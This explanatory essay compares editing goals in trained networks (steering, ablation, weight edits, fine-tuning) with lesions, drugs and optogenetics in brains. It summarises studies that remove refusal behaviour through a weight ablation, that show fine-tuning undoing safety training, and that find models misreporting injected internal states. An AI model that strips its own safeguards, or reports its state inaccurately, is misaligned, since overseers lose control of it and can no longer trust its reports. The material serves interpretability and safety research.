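# How Editing Goals in Trained Networks Differs from Intervening on Brains

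## Changing a goal in a brain and in a network

Neuroscientists have changed what animals pursue by destroying brain tissue, passing current through it and giving drugs, and doctors have done some of the same things to people. AI researchers now try something comparable with artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI systems, by changing numbers inside a trained network so that its behavior is directed toward a different outcome. The record of interventions on brains is much longer, so people sometimes use it to predict what edits to networks will do. How good those predictions are depends on what produced the results in brains and whether networks have it too.

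### Weights, activations and goals

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. The weights are the numbers that control this arithmetic, and a large network has billions of them. The activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing one input.

According to *Week 2*, a Northeastern University course page on steering, a network's weights start out random. A training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights a little to reduce that error, and repeats this millions of times. Nobody decides what any single part will do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. A researcher who wants to change a goal in a network therefore has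 to find it first, much as a neuroscientist does.

After training, developers normally run the network with frozen weights, which do not change while the network is in use. Retraining here means any later learning, including fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on new examples) and continued reinforcement learning (in which a reward signal drives the changes).

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Its central feature is the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory, because each layer reads from it and adds to it without overwriting what is there. Some additions come from attention heads, small components that fetch information from earlier words.

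In this comparison, a goal is whatever inside a system directs its behavior toward one kind of outcome across many situations. In animals, the familiar examples are drives such as hunger, which are persistent sources of motivation that rise and fall with the body's state. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a part that learns during the animal's life, a bit like a network in training, and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals and rewards that shape this learning.

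A network has no body to keep fed, and it is less clear what should count as a goal in one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Attributing goals is easier in small networks. In 2023 the AI researcher Alex Turner studied one that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, it was rewarded for reaching cheese that always lay near the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, so the network seems to have learned a tendency to move toward each.

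In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require a goal in a language model to exist before the action starts, to be able to lead to different actions in different settings, and to last until the action is finished. They gave a coding model lists of small programming tasks and found 122 attention heads whose outputs encoded the next task. When they copied those outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, just before the code for the task began, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in 96% of cases. This is good evidence that something goal-like exists inside the network and that researchers can move it. But these goals are very different from hunger, because they come from the prompt and last only a few lines of code. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the prompt to recover them.

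### Interventions on brains

A lesion is the permanent destruction of brain tissue. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe two ways to make one in animals. A surgeon can open the skull and remove tissue by suction, or inject a toxin that overstimulates neurons until they die. Suction also cuts the fibers of passage, the nerve fibers that only pass through the region, while toxins can spare them.

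Other methods switch a brain region off temporarily. Muscimol, an injected drug that quiets neurons, takes effect within 10 to 20 minutes and wears off after a few hours. Drugs given elsewhere in the body can also reach the brain. GLP-1 medications, such as Ozempic, mimic hormones involved in appetite, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that scientists are studying whether they also affect addiction, motivation and pleasure.

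Electrical stimulation sends current into tissue through electrodes, and magnetic pulses can induce a current from outside the skull. Genetically targeted control is the most precise of these tools. A virus makes chosen cells produce a protein that responds to light (optogenetics) or to a special drug (chemogenetics), which lets the experimenter switch those cells on or off for anything from milliseconds to hours. Bell and Bultitude caution that often only a fraction of the intended cells respond.

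A temporary intervention on a brain may still have lasting effects. Bell and Bultitude point out that even reversible methods do not rule out reorganization. *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*, an explanatory video, likens steering networks to electrode stimulation, saying that both act on the fly and leave the system unmodified, but "unmodified" is too strong for brains.

A temporary intervention may not have the same effect as a permanent one. Bell and Bultitude cite work on the frontal eye fields, a region that helps control eye movements. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at holding back eye movements, while magnetic stimulation meant to disrupt the same region made people better at it. If a result can reverse between two methods used on human brains, we need some evidence before applying it to a network.

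### Interventions on networks

Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs. Write the activations at some layer as a list of numbers h, the direction as v, and the strength as α:

h' = h + αv

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this addition as the most popular form of steering. Researchers usually find v by subtracting one set of activations from another. Turner ran the maze network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. In his simplified illustration, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the "cheese vector" is (1, 1). The real vector had 32,768 entries. When he subtracted it from the network's activations as the mouse moved through the maze, the mouse often went past the cheese. Oddly, adding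 the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

Ablation removes or overwrites the contribution of one part of a network. The part can be a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the activations. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The term h·v measures how much of h lies along v. If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, steering gives (3, 4) + 2(1, 0) = (5, 4). For ablation, h·v = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, so the result is (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4).

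Now suppose a second input produces h = (1, 4). Steering moves it to (3, 4), still 2 short of the first input's new value. Ablation moves it to (0, 4), where it also moved the first input. Steering shifts every input by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between inputs along v that ablation erases.

Both formulas act on activations, so their direct effect ends when the researcher stops applying them. A direct weight edit stays. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show how to turn an ablation into one. Let W be a matrix of weights that writes into the residual stream, and z the numbers that feed into it, so that the matrix writes Wz. Replace W with

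W' = W − v(vᵀW)

and the matrix writes Wz − v(vᵀWz), which is the ablation formula again with Wz in the place of h. Where it used to write (3, 4) it now writes (0, 4), without anyone intervening during the run. With every such matrix edited, nothing writes along v any more. Steering by a fixed amount does not convert this way, because the added αv does not depend on z. What Glass and colleagues build in instead is amplification, which multiplies whatever already lies along v. That is weaker in one respect: if h = (0, 4), amplification leaves it at (0, 4), while steering with α = 2 moves it to (2, 4).

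Cruder weight edits look more like surgery. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) makes "lesions" by randomly setting between a quarter and all of one component's weights to zero.

In fine-tuning, the researcher chooses the examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change, possibly all of them. For brains, the closest equivalent is probably teaching rather than surgery.

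| System | Intervention | What it acts on | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Lesion | Tissue in one region | Permanent |
| Brain | Electrical stimulation | Cells and fibers near the electrode | Temporary, roughly as long as the current |
| Brain | Drug | Cells sensitive to the drug, wherever it reaches | Temporary, a few hours for muscimol |
| Brain | Genetically targeted control | Chosen cell types or pathways | Temporary, milliseconds to hours |
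| Network | Steering | Activations | Temporary, while the researcher applies it |
| Network | Ablation | Activations, or the weights that produce them | Temporary on activations, permanent on weights |
| Network | Direct weight edit | Chosen weights | Permanent |
| Network | Fine-tuning | Potentially all weights | Permanent |

"Permanent" means less for a network than for a brain, since anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can put them back.

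### The argument from precedent

Someone who predicts the effect of a network edit from brain research is making an argument like this:

1. An intervention on brains had result R.
2. Networks resemble brains in certain respects.
3. So a similar edit to a network will have result R.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as the general form of an argument from analogy. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument's strength depends on how much the resemblance supports the conclusion.

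Comparing brains with networks supports opposite predictions about equally well. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that weak steering of a person would look like an intrusive thought, which people mostly do not act on, and that strong steering would look like obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes people less effective. The post concludes that steering very capable AI systems will probably fail too. One commenter replied that the brain's own chemical signals look a lot like steering vectors, which suggests that steering can work very well. Another answered that brains develop together with their hormones and produce them in response to events, and that hormones reach a far larger share of the brain than a vector added at one layer reaches in a network. Turner had drawn the comparison in the other direction, imagining that someone records a person's brain activity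 with and without the smell of a donut, then adds the difference back later at work so that the person wants donuts.

All of these people can point to real similarities, but adding up similarities does not strengthen an argument from analogy. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse explained why in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she wrote an analogy as a table with one column for each system. Horizontal relations run across the table and are the similarities between the systems, such as brains and networks both having many connected units. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the properties of a single system, mainly as cause and effect. For Hesse, an argument from analogy is acceptable only if the known similarities are causally connected to the result in the first system and nobody has shown that the second system lacks the essential causes.

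Similarities without that connection do not support an inference, however many there are. "Has the same color as" has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", but the fact that swans of the same color gather in groups is no reason to think that lines of equal length do. Greater similarity can even suggest the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars did. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because it was warmer, and cold makes life less likely.

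Brains and networks can also do the same task in different ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. People might do this by carrying digits, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers only understood afterwards.

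Hesse's conditions are somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that lightning, too, would be attracted to pointed metal. His guess was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Hesse also treated some differences as essential regardless of what the argument was about. The philosopher Paul Bartha's later version fixes this by asking what produced the result in question and whether a difference between the systems interferes with that. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general template can separate good analogies from bad ones, and would look at the facts of each case.

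### When a lesson carries over

This leads to a three-step test. The first step is to identify what causes R in brains. The second is to check whether networks contain that cause or something else with the same effect. If they contain neither, the brain result gives no reason to expect R in a network, although R could still happen for an unrelated reason. The third is to look for direct evidence from networks, which outweighs the analogy whether or not the two agree.

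The cause matters even when a brain and a network appear to show the same result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the recovery of song in zebra finches after a permanent lesion with the way later parts of a network partly compensate for ablated attention heads. But a network with frozen weights cannot have relearned anything.

Removing a brain region can damage a behavior the region has no part in if the surgeon also cuts fibers of passage, which only pass through the region. A trained network has no literal fibers to cut. If a researcher ablates the output of one attention head, only that head's contribution to the residual stream disappears at that point.

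Ablating a direction in the residual stream differs from ablating one head's output because the stream is a sum of what all the components write. If one head writes (1, 1) and the other components write (2, 3), the total is (3, 4). Removing the head's output leaves (2, 3). Ablating the direction v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). This deletes both the head's 1 and the 2 that the other components wrote in that direction. The surgical lesson about cutting fibers therefore applies to ablating a direction but not to ablating a single head's output. Only an experiment on the network can show whether the extra loss changes its behavior.

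## What full access to a network provides

White-box access is the ability to read and set every weight and activation of a network. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone can have it for a model whose weights are public. Neuroscientists have nothing close to it for brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by the AI researcher Chris Olah, lists six advantages that studying networks has over neuroscience. Most of them come from four abilities: reading every part of the system, setting every part, repeating a trial from an identical state, and copying the system so that an edited version can run beside an unedited one.

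### Four abilities

Researchers routinely record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of inputs. These recordings have no noise, and researchers can return to the same unchanged neurons for anything they missed. Recordings from brains cover only a sample of the cells. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, wrote that most datasets at the time covered hundreds of cells over tens of minutes. Recordings have since grown much larger, but in mammals they still miss most of the brain.

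Full access also lets researchers read a network's connections. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an entire fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons, but a wiring map does not directly give the strength of each connection. A network's weights give both the wiring and the strengths, which can help researchers plan an edit. For example, a preliminary post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the downstream connections of a feature (a pattern of activity that researchers associate with some concept) predict whether it will steer behavior.

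Neuroscientists can control chosen neurons with light, a technique called optogenetics, which Olah calls a major advance for the field. In a network, anyone with access can set any neuron to any value or change a single weight. Olah cites a 2020 experiment in which researchers ablated the features a game-playing agent used to recognize one kind of enemy. The agent could no longer recognize that enemy but kept its other skills.

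An animal is never in quite the same state for a second trial, because it is more tired or less hungry and may remember the first. A network with frozen weights keeps nothing from earlier trials, so the same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of probabilities, but the researcher can reuse the same random numbers or always take the most probable word. If the model is an agent that edits files or browses the web, the researcher also has to reset the files and websites, which is harder.

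Copying matters most for measuring what an edit did. For an input x, the effect of an edit is the difference

f_edited(x) − f_original(x)

and with two copies a researcher can observe both terms. With a brain only one of them is available at a time, so the experimenter has to estimate the other from different animals or from the same animal earlier. Suppose an edit makes a model choose a certain action on 12 prompts out of 1,000 where it did not before, and changes nothing else. Running both copies finds exactly those 12. Now suppose a drug has the same small effect on rats that choose the action about half the time. Between two groups with 1,000 independent trials each, chance alone produces a typical difference of about 2.2 percentage points, and an effect of 1.2 points would disappear in it.

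Copies also let different laboratories study the same system. Olah and colleagues all knew that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detected cars. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because the probe has to come out or the animal dies. Other laboratories can't study that neuron in their own animals, because those animals don't have it.

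Finally, developers can reverse an edit exactly by restoring a saved copy of the network, while even a temporary intervention on a brain may not be exactly reversible. But restoring the copy does not undo what the edited model did in the meantime, such as sending emails or writing text that developers then used to train another model.

Another advantage Olah describes is that image networks have few distinct neurons to study, because they reuse the same weights at many positions in a picture. Olah counted about 1,000 for early vision in InceptionV1, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. A person can look at 1,000 neurons one by one, but today's large language models have far too many for that.

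### A fully known chip

Olah wrote that access to all of a network's weights gives researchers, in principle, everything they need to reason through the network and understand it, though he called this tricky. Jonas and Kording had already tested a similar idea on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. Hobbyists had photographed the chip's circuits and built a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording could read, set, repeat and copy whatever they liked. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

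First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that a given game happens to need at startup, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

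Recording did not help much more. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording present had any direct role in setting it. They also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six signals. One matched the chip's clock, and another showed when the chip switched between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but an engineer could not have used them to work out how the chip computes anything.

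The study tests methods more than access. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can often make a network do this by choosing its inputs, and they have sometimes worked out a network's whole method, as with the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic. Still, the Donkey Kong mistake can also happen with networks, because many behaviors can share one low-level part and an experimenter tests only a few of them. If ablating an attention head removes one goal-directed behavior and leaves two others intact, that is about as much evidence for a "goal head" as Jonas and Kording had for a Donkey Kong transistor.

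Being able to read everything also makes it easier to find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods for explaining networks give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a researcher checks 100,000 neurons for a link to some goal, and 1 in 100 unrelated neurons passes by luck, they will get about 1,000 false matches. White-box access also makes the right control easy to run, which is to randomize a copy's weights, repeat the analysis and see whether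 the "goal" is still there.

### Searching for the right parts

Removing one part at a time has another weakness. Suppose a network takes an action whenever either of two attention heads calls for it. Ablating one head changes nothing, because the other is enough, and only ablating both reveals what they do. So the researcher has to try combinations. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. The number of pairs is

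144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296

and a computer can ablate them one by one. There are 487,344 groups of three and about 8 × 10^14 groups of ten. If groups can have any size, each head is either in or out, and the number of subsets is

2^144 ≈ 2 × 10^43

At a billion ablations per second, testing every combination of attention heads in a very small model would take about 7 × 10^26 years, even without testing the model's other components.

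Practical methods take shortcuts instead of searching this way. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any shortcut could work for all networks. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons, and one of their problems is to find a limited number of neurons whose removal changes the network's output on a given input. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Getting approximate answers with guarantees is also hard, even for shallow networks. The same is true of finding neurons that change the output when they are held at a fixed value, or when their activations are replaced with those from another run.

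For a single input, finding the right neurons is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires removing them and running the network once. That run doesn't show what happens on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also studied sufficient circuits, which reproduce the network's behavior without the rest of the network. Finding a small circuit that does this on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder. This all-inputs problem is closer to the one that matters for editing goals, because a goal affects behavior across many situations, and a circuit that matches the network on every test a researcher ran can still fail on a new input.

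Finding the smallest circuit that produces a behavior is much harder than finding any circuit that produces it and has at least one part known to be indispensable to that circuit. In GPT-2 Small, one can ablate the heads one after another until none is left. If the behavior is gone at the end, it must have broken at some step. The circuit just before that step still produced the behavior, and the head removed at that step was indispensable to it. This takes at most 144 runs, but the result depends on the order of removal, and the circuit may contain many heads that do nothing for the behavior. Testing every subset of a short list of candidate heads is also feasible, since ten heads have only 1,024 subsets.

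If most computer scientists are right, these proofs rule out a fast procedure that is certain to find the relevant parts of any network. They concern the worst case, and they are about multilayer perceptrons, a simpler design that transformers contain as a component. Training might produce networks that are easier to search, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A particular goal may still be easy to find, as when Turner got the cheese vector from a single subtraction. Even when the relevant parts are correctly located, their location does not reliably show where to edit.

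People with complete access to large language models still do not fully understand them. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behavior. Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that the team had shifted over the past year toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey attributes Anthropic's shift to present needs. The team wanted to investigate cases of misbehavior, and worried that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. The shift is therefore only weak evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

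Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata blames the early evidence for this on flawed network designs and weak tools, and reports that with better designs, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers will have an easier time searching for a goal because they will know what the individual neurons represent, but they will still have to find out which neurons act together.

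### Reports from patients and models

Human patients can describe how their wants have changed, and no amount of access completely replaces those descriptions. Someone on an appetite drug may eat less because she no longer wants food, or because she wants it but feels too sick to eat. Her meals look the same in both cases, but she can tell her doctor which it is, and she remembers how hungry she used to be. Her report is not conclusive, because people are sometimes wrong about their own motives, but a rat cannot give one.

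Language models also answer questions about what they want. But because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people describe their inner lives, they can give convincing answers that have nothing to do with their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could detect a change to its internal state. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [word]", subtracted the average activations for other words, and used the result as a steering vector for that concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

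A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought, named the concept and stayed coherent. It also had to report the thought before using the word, since otherwise it might only have noticed something odd in its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence where it made no sense, and then changed its answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, a general bias toward saying yes.

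Later studies found broadly similar abilities, with large differences between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts 100 times each. The average detection rate was 38.2% and the median 30%, but the model noticed 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never noticed 63 others. A detection counted even if the model named the wrong concept, so these figures are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. The model easily detected garlic and thunderstorms but never irony, karma or pillows. Lindsey's model had done best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so it is hard to predict from either study which injections another model would notice.

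Detecting a change and identifying it seem to be partly separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on the open-weight models Qwen and Llama with 821 concepts. Both models detected many injections and gave no false alarms in a combined 80 control trials, but they often named the wrong concept. A patient who says only that something feels different tells the doctor much less than one who says she no longer wants to drink.

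A model's activations can also contain information that its answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. The model normally denied that anything had happened, and its detection rate was 0.3%. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. Even when the model denied the injection, its middle layers showed signs of detection, which faded toward the final layers. White-box access can therefore make up for some of what a model fails to report. The model's answers were still a limited guide to which concept had been injected. They carried 1.05 bits of information about it, while perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts, the number used in the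 test, takes about 3.17 bits.

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives more reason to doubt what a model says about an edited goal. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when he injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. The injection had changed the state that its answer about intent depended on. Editing a goal could likewise lead a model to present the new goal as one it had all along.

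None of these experiments changed a goal, and in most of them the question mentioned that someone might have interfered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A permanent edit to the weights adds another difficulty, because the model usually has no memory of being different. The unedited copy can partly replace that memory, because a researcher can ask both versions what they would choose and why, then compare their answers with what each one does.

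Full access to a network rules out noise, irreversible damage and the lack of an exact control as causes of a misleading result. In the work on the frontal eye fields, permanent damage and magnetic stimulation had opposite effects, but they were tested on different people. A researcher could test a temporary ablation and a permanent edit on copies of the same model, so any difference in their effects would have to come from the interventions. The researcher would still have to choose which parts to ablate, and would not know what happens on untested inputs. Better access alone is no reason to discard a lesson from neuroscience that comes from either of these remaining problems.

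## Learning after the intervention

An animal keeps learning after an intervention on its brain, and what it learns can weaken or hide the effect. Freezing a network's weights keeps its connections from changing, but an edit may still not last, because the network can change in other places and developers do not always keep the weights frozen.

### Where a system can change

After an intervention, a system can change in its momentary activity, in the record it carries forward, or in its connections.

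Momentary activity (neurons firing in a brain or activations in a network) sometimes offsets part of an intervention immediately, without any learning.

The record is whatever the system keeps from recent events without changing its connections. In an animal this is working memory, and in a language model it is the context, which includes the text of the conversation so far and the activations stored for it. Many AI agents also write notes to files and read them in later sessions.

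*From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that people can remove a steering vector instantly. However, the text the model wrote under its influence remains. Suppose a researcher steers an agent toward caution while it plans a task, then stops. The cautious plan is still in the context, and the agent will probably follow it. Text written before an edit can also counteract the edit. If a weight edit removes an agent's preference for one supplier, its earlier notes may still contain recommendations for that supplier. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that their coding model keeps re-reading the prompt to recover its current goal, and an agent that re-reads old notes might similarly recover a goal that an edit removed.

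A brain's connections change through plasticity while the animal uses them, and the animal has its own lasting source of reward, whereas a network's weights change only when someone runs a training procedure on it.

| Place of change | Brain | Network with frozen weights | Network in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary activity | Open | Open | Open |
| Record carried forward | Open (working memory) | Open (context, stored notes) | Open (context, stored notes) |
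| Connections or weights | Open at all times, but more so early in life | Closed | Open while training runs |

### Hunger neurons in newborn and adult mice

The same damage to a brain can have different effects depending on when it happens. The clearest example involves AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the brain. They become active when an animal is short of energy, and switching them on with light makes mice start eating, as Cansell, Denis and colleagues report in *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* (2012).

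In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice* (2005), Luquet, Perez and colleagues bred mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin, so that they could kill these neurons at any age by injecting the toxin. Mice that lost the neurons soon after birth ate almost normally, but those that lost them as adults rapidly starved. The researchers concluded that the surrounding network can compensate for an early loss, but does not readily do so once the neurons have become essential.

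Part of the reason may be that this system is still incomplete in newborn mice. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, several connections from AgRP neurons to other regions form only about a week after birth. So the newborn brain probably grows up without a hunger system rather than recovering one it had lost.

In an adult, other brain regions already depend on a steady signal from AgRP neurons. One of these regions, the parabrachial nucleus, relays information about taste, fullness and sickness. AgRP neurons normally inhibit it, so it becomes overactive when they die. Cansell and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing the missing inhibition there was enough to prevent the loss of appetite.

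The adult brain can also adapt somewhat. Cansell and colleagues cite later studies in which adult mice adjusted to the loss of Agrp neurons and ate adequately. In *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* (2019), adults fed through a tube into the stomach survived the loss and kept gaining weight, although they put on less fat than normal mice. Starvation may therefore kill many adults before slower plasticity can work. Developers can keep training a network that fails every test for weeks, because failing does not destroy it.

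The size of the effect also depends on the method. *Effects of Hypothalamic Neurodegeneration on Energy Balance* (2005) used a different way of killing AgRP neurons and found only a mild reduction in body fat. Compensation is one possible explanation, but some neurons may also have survived, and the mice had a different genetic background.

The early-ablated mice ate normally but were abnormal in ways that measuring only daily food intake would have missed. Cansell and colleagues report that they became obese on ordinary food and had high insulin levels. Mice without working AgRP neurons also had a stronger preference for places they associated with cocaine. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant* (2026) describes tests on mice given limited food and access to a running wheel, a combination that leads to dangerous weight loss. A transplant of fat from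 obese mice gave some protection, but not to mice that had lost their AgRP neurons as newborns.

A young brain cannot compensate for every loss. Leptin is a hormone from fat tissue that reduces appetite. In *Specific subpopulations of hypothalamic leptin receptor-expressing neurons*, Rupp, Allison and colleagues (2018) deleted its receptor from different groups of mouse neurons early in development. Deleting it from AgRP neurons made the mice only 2 to 3 grams heavier, whereas earlier studies had found that the same deletion in adults causes marked obesity. But early deletion from a much larger group, about half of the leptin-sensitive neurons in the hypothalamus, still caused severe obesity. Deleting the receptor from another group of about the same size did not increase body fat, so the number of neurons does not explain the difference.

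The newborn result occurred because the rest of the brain was still forming its connections when the neurons disappeared. Only a network still in training is in a similar state, so the nearest equivalent to the newborn experiment would be to remove a component partway through training and then continue training. Ablating a component of a finished network and leaving its weights frozen is closer to the adult experiment, though the adult mouse still has some plasticity.

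### Retraining a damaged language model

Researchers have also damaged finished networks and then resumed training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, took three small language models that could label names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked each model's neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

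One of the models, DistilBERT, had an F1 score of 0.937 before the ablation. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. DistilBERT's score fell to 0.034 after the ablation, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

Neurons in later layers had represented the concept most strongly before the damage. When the network relearned the concept during retraining, its representation shifted toward earlier layers. The neurons that came to represent it had often responded to related concepts before the damage, and they kept some of that role. Someone who inspected only the original neurons would not have found the recovered concept.

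Removing half of a model's neurons is a crude intervention, and the ranking did not always identify the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, the second model, removing a random half of the neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons. The model recovered more slowly from the random removal but eventually did slightly better than before. Lo and colleagues also retrained on the task that needed the missing concept. Their experiment therefore shows that a network can relearn something when training rewards it, but does not show that the concept would have returned during training on something else.

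Glass and colleagues tested retraining that put much less pressure on models to undo the edit. They suppressed the tendency of five larger models to refuse harmful requests by building an ablation into their weights. The average refusal rate on test prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions and answers, in which only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. The same fine-tuning raised the rate in unedited models only from 90% to 94%.

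Fine-tuning had restored only about 1% of the deleted component on average, so the edit was still in place and the behavior must have come back by some other route, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. Fine-tuning may have strengthened parts of the models that already supported refusal, or created new ones. Checking that an edit is still present in the weights therefore does not show that it still works.

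Retraining does not always undo an edit. Glass and colleagues also amplified a direction that made answers shorter, cutting their average length from 108 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 61. After the same fine-tuning, the average was 69, although one model returned to its original length. A different kind of retraining, in which a second model scored the answers, left both edits almost intact. It also used different data, so the training method may not be why the edits survived.

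Glass and colleagues think the strength of the pressure against an edit determines how much of it survives. This explanation fits the fine-tuning data, which contained some refusals but little that rewarded long answers. They did not run a direct test, which would vary the share of opposing examples and keep everything else the same.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general reason why changes to a model might fade. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it on much smaller datasets to make it helpful and safe. Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if further training tends to return it to its pretrained behavior.

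In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model, saved copies at three points during training, and then trained earlier and later copies to imitate each other. Training error was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later copy imitated the earlier one, although the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The test is imperfect because the two directions used different answers as training data, and the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

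The other experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost that safety faster at first, before the decline leveled off. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

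Their explanation starts from the link between prediction and data compression. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a compression program can store that word in about

−log₂ p

bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text better therefore also makes it better at compressing that text. But a model has a limited size and cannot compress everything perfectly, so it saves the most space overall by favoring the largest dataset.

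Ji and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when a small new dataset joins a large pretraining dataset and a smaller alignment dataset. Compression of both old datasets gets worse, and up to a constant factor,

loss on alignment data ≈ k × loss on pretraining data

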